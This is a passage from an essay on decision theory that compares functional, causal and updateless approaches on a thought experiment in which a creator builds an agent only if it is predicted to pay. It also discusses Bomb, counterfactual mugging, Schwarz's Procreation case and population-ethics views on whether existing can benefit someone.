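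Even with a perfect link, the agent has to care about the right individual. A commenter on MacAskill's critique considered a selfish agent that can't tell whether it is real or a simulation. If it is a simulation, it will end as soon as it chooses, so its choice makes no difference to it. It therefore does whatever is best for it if it is real. In the creator case, such an agent refuses to pay. It would pay only if it cared, in the event that it is the model, about the agent the creator would then build. A causal decision theorist who thinks she may be the simulation has a reason to pay only if she has the same concern.

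The commenter noted that updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and nothing in a history marks which person is "me". Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself before she saw her situation. The commenter answered that it was hard to show that her selfish choice was wrong if she hadn't bound herself, which the creator's agent never had the chance to do.

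### A creator that never makes mistakes

If the creator is always right, no agent can both exist and refuse. So the agent that gets built is comparing a payoff of 90 with a payoff of 100 that no agent can receive.

Choosing between policies avoids the contradiction because a policy specifies an action for each possible observation. Here, the observation is "I exist, and the creator is asking for 10". If the policy is to refuse, the creator's model refuses when given that input, and the creator discards the design. The input never occurs outside the model, and the policy is worth 0. If the policy is to pay, the creator builds the agent, and the policy is worth 90. We never have to imagine a built agent that refuses, but we do have to accept that there is a fact about what a design would do with an input it may never receive, as we already do for calculators.

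An agent that chooses a policy in advance can still use what it learns later. MacAskill objects that someone who judges by her earlier probabilities would order an avocado sandwich over hummus because she once expected to prefer it, even after tasting both and preferring hummus. Demski answers that the best policy is to order whichever one you turn out to like. The creator's agent can likewise use everything it learns after it is built, except that it won't treat its existence as a reason to refuse.

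Some defenders of these theories make stronger claims. A commenter on Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* quotes Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Eliezer Yudkowsky, as claiming that all decision-making power comes from "the ability to induce contradictions". On this view, an agent compares its options so that choosing a bad one would be contradictory. Another writer argued that your decision determines whether you are real or merely hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He is surely right, and an agent that has been built can say the same. An updateless agent can agree with him and still pay, because its reason for paying is that this was the best policy in advance, not that refusing would make it vanish.

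Demski suggests that a decision problem should come with a reliable way of putting agents into it. No procedure can put a refuser into a problem with a perfect creator, so on this view that problem doesn't exist. If the creator is 99% accurate, one refuser in a hundred faces the choice, and the advance calculation gives that outcome a weight of 1%.

### When only a past prediction is at stake

MacAskill's main example against FDT, called Bomb, doesn't put anyone's existence in doubt. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right box costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. FDT tells you to take the left box,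 because people with that policy almost always find it empty and save $100.

MacAskill thinks this violates a basic requirement he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. Demski compares the person who sees the bomb to a gambler who has just lost at odds of a trillion trillion to one. He says the bet was still a good one, even though it obviously lost.

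The creator's agent also violates Guaranteed Payoffs when it pays, since it takes 90 when it could have had 100. But in Bomb, someone who follows the recommended policy can burn to death through bad luck, whereas if the creator wrongly rejects a design that would have paid, no agent exists to suffer.

| Case | What the prediction settles | What happens if a follower of the recommended policy is unlucky |
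|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Whether a box holds a million dollars | A living person gets nothing |
| Bomb | Whether a box holds a bomb | A living person burns to death |
| The creator | Whether the agent exists | Nobody exists |
| Prometheus | Whether the person exists | Nobody exists |

We can say what a failed prediction is worth to the person in the first two cases because they still exist when it fails. The last two cases require us to assign a value to never existing.

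Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, can take either form. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. He tells you that it landed tails and asks for the $100. In this version, only a sum of money in another possible world depends on what you would do.

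Now suppose the creator tosses the coin. On tails, it builds the agent regardless and asks it for 10. On heads, it asks for nothing, but builds the agent only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. If never existing still counts as 0, the expected value before the toss is 1/2 × 90 + 1/2 × 99 = 94.5 for paying and 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 1 = 50.5 for refusing, so an updateless agent pays.

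But an agent that hears the request knows that the coin landed tails, so no prediction affected whether it exists. It is paying for its existence in a world it knows isn't the actual one, whereas in the original case it pays for something that happened. A person could reasonably find the original payment fair and this one absurd, though an updateless agent treats them alike.

### Is existing better than never existing?

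The advance calculation requires the agent to compare a life worth 100 with no life. Population ethicists disagree about whether existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing.

John Broome argues in *Ethics out of Economics* (1999) that existing can't be better for someone than never existing. If it were, she would have been worse off had she never existed, but then there would have been no one to be worse off. Derek Parfit had suggested in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that causing someone to exist can be good for her, and so benefit her, even if the alternative wouldn't have been worse for her.

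In *The Value of Existence* (2015), Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz reject a step in Broome's argument. They treat "better for" as a relation between a person and two states of affairs, which holds only if the person exists. Someone who exists can therefore truly say that existing is better for her than never existing. It doesn't follow that she would have been worse off if she had never existed, because the relation can't hold without her. They imagine a guardian angel who cares only about her, and ask whether the angel should prefer, for her sake, that she exist or that she never exist.

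If Broome is right, a purely self-interested agent has no basis for the 0 in the calculation. It can compare only lives it might lead, and it prefers the one worth 100, so it refuses. On Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's view, a built agent can say that it is better off for having been built, and may use this in judging its policy. But the comparison holds only in worlds where the creator has already built it. On Parfit's view, the agent benefits from being built but isn't harmed by not being built, whereas expected utility gives equal weight to missing out on 100 and losing 100.

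Decision theory needs only a preference. *You're in Newcomb's Box* observes that some people would hate to stop existing but wouldn't mind never having existed, while its author scores "the universe higher for having me in it". He can hold this preference about what the world contains without claiming that he would have been worse off in a world without him. Someone who lacks the preference can accept every probability in the creator case and still refuse.

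If the agent's life would be worth −20 before any payment, it would instead want to be the kind of agent that refuses. The policy of paying is worth 0.99 × −30, or −29.7, while the policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × −20, or −0.2. Refusing does better mainly because the creator seldom builds agents that refuse.

### The Procreation case

Schwarz argues against FDT with a case called Procreation, in which a man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He prefers a miserable life to none, and he probably wouldn't exist if FDT recommended not having children, so FDT tells him to have them. A man who follows CDT doesn't have children and has a much better life.

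*Defending Functional Decision Theory* (Heighn, 2022) values a life without children at $1,000,000 and a life with them at $100,000, and assumes that the father's choice matches the son's with a probability of 0.99. For a son who uses FDT, the expected value of having children is 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000, and that of not having them is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. A son who uses CDT takes his father's choice as given and compares $100,000 with $1,000,000. The problem has the same structure as the creator case, but 90% of the value of a life is at stake instead of 10%.

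Heighn objects that the two sons face different problems. The father follows FDT in both cases, so the son who uses CDT benefits from a policy he doesn't share. If the father follows CDT instead, a son who uses FDT can decline safely. In Heighn's fairer version, the father follows the same decision procedure as the son. Sons who use FDT then live miserably, and sons who use CDT almost certainly never exist.

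Yudkowsky and Soares had restricted their claims in *Functional Decision Theory* to "fair" problems, where the result depends only on what the agent does or would do in that problem. The creator case seems fair by this standard, because the creator doesn't care which theory an agent uses, and an agent that pays out of gratitude does just as well. Schwarz and MacAskill object that the standard is vague and that a causal decision theorist won't accept it. A causal decision theorist thinks the result depends on the creator's earlier action, which is outside the agent's control.

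A critic of FDT questions the comparison itself in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, arguing that a theory of rational choice should say which act is rational, not which kind of agent it is best to be. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, the same critic adds that being rational won't always benefit you in a world rigged against rational people. A commenter on Heighn's post objected more specifically to the claim that FDT wins the fairer version: "you already exist!" The commenter argued that counting nonexistence as a loss requires caring about how many possible branches of the world contain you, which is arguably just a preference.

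The father also poses a problem, because his own existence doesn't depend on whether he has a son. He needs some other reason to accept misery. He might have one if his own father had faced the same choice, and so on back through the generations. One commenter on Schwarz's post concluded that the case is impossible, because the first ancestor would have had no reason to have children. Schwarz answered that the son only has reason to believe his father faced the same choice, and needn't be certain.

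To model the regress, we can suppose that every man in a line of n generations follows the same policy, and that the first exists in any case. If they all have children, there are n lives worth $100,000 each; otherwise there is one life worth $1,000,000. A total utilitarian prefers the longer line if it has more than ten generations, while an average utilitarian prefers the single life. If the first man is selfish and knows he is first, he chooses not to have children, though his descendants would want him to have them. ADT leaves this conflict between agents with different interests to negotiation. Schwarz says he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT users do better in Procreation. He is right if we compare the average welfare of those who exist, but long lines of FDT users do better in total welfare.

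Schwarz would rather keep CDT and change what agents want, by building agents that care about others. In the creator case, a designer could make an agent that gets more than 10 units of satisfaction from repaying its creator. Paying would then be the right choice under CDT. Heighn compares this to fixing a bad chess program by declaring the opening position a win. That criticism is fair if the question is what an ungrateful agent should do, but it is a weak objection for someone designing agents.

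MacAskill suggests judging acts and dispositions separately, using CDT for both. Refusing could then be the right act even though being a payer is the right disposition. This works for people who face many similar dilemmas or whose dispositions others can detect. It doesn't help the creator's agent, because the creator has already made the prediction by the time the agent can choose its disposition. Only someone who worked on the agent's design before the prediction could have had a causal reason to make it a payer.

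### Parents and evolution as predictors

Although nobody we know of was built by a creator who asked for 10 units of welfare, *You're in Newcomb's Box* argues that evolution put us all in a similar position. Natural selection tends to produce people who will have many descendants. According to the argument, if you would take one box in order to have been created by Prometheus, you should also have many children in order to have been created by evolution, and sometimes even cheat or commit violence if that would spread your genes. The author finds this conclusion repugnant and asks readers to refute it.

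In most of the replies, the objection is that evolution doesn't predict anything. It produced you because your ancestors reproduced, and it contains no model of your decision. One commenter gave an example in which you have a 95% chance of choosing as your parents did. Your choice would then be a good predictor of theirs if you knew nothing else. But you know that you exist, so you already know what they chose, and your choice gives you no further evidence about it. The author replied that the same reasoning would lead you to take both boxes whenever you can see the million dollars. This is correct, so the commenter's argument works only for people who already treat their existence as given.

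An updateless agent needs a different answer. Let a be the probability that you would exist if your policy were to make some sacrifice, and b the probability if it weren't. If your life is worth 100 and never existing counts as 0, the largest sacrifice worth making is:

100 × (1 − b/a)

With the creator, a is 0.99 and b is 0.01, so the limit is about 98.99. With evolution, a and b are probably almost equal, because your ancestors had children for their own reasons and hardly any of them had heard of an argument like this one. If your policy changes the probability only from 0.495 to 0.5, the limit is 1. One commenter imagined a planet where conditions stay the same for an enormous number of generations and no knowledge passes between them. People there might have to take the argument seriously, because their ancestors would have faced the same question and reasoned about it in exactly the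 same way.

Parents are better candidates than evolution because they can think about what a future child will be like. The author says he might have used parents as his example, since some couples are confident about how a child will turn out and wouldn't have had one otherwise. If parents guessed correctly 60% of the time, whichever way the child would decide, a would be 0.6 and b would be 0.4. The limit would then be about 33, so an updateless child who cared about having existed should give up to a third of its life's value to be what its parents hoped for.

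Real parents probably know far less than that. They can't study a blueprint of a particular child before conception, and their expectations reflect their own hopes and circumstances more than the child's later reasoning. Even if the child turns out as they expected, their decision to have a child must also have depended on what this child would decide in this situation, and the same child must have been at stake. If they would otherwise have had a different child a month later, a total utilitarian has little reason to make the sacrifice, though a child who cares only about its own body might still have reason to.
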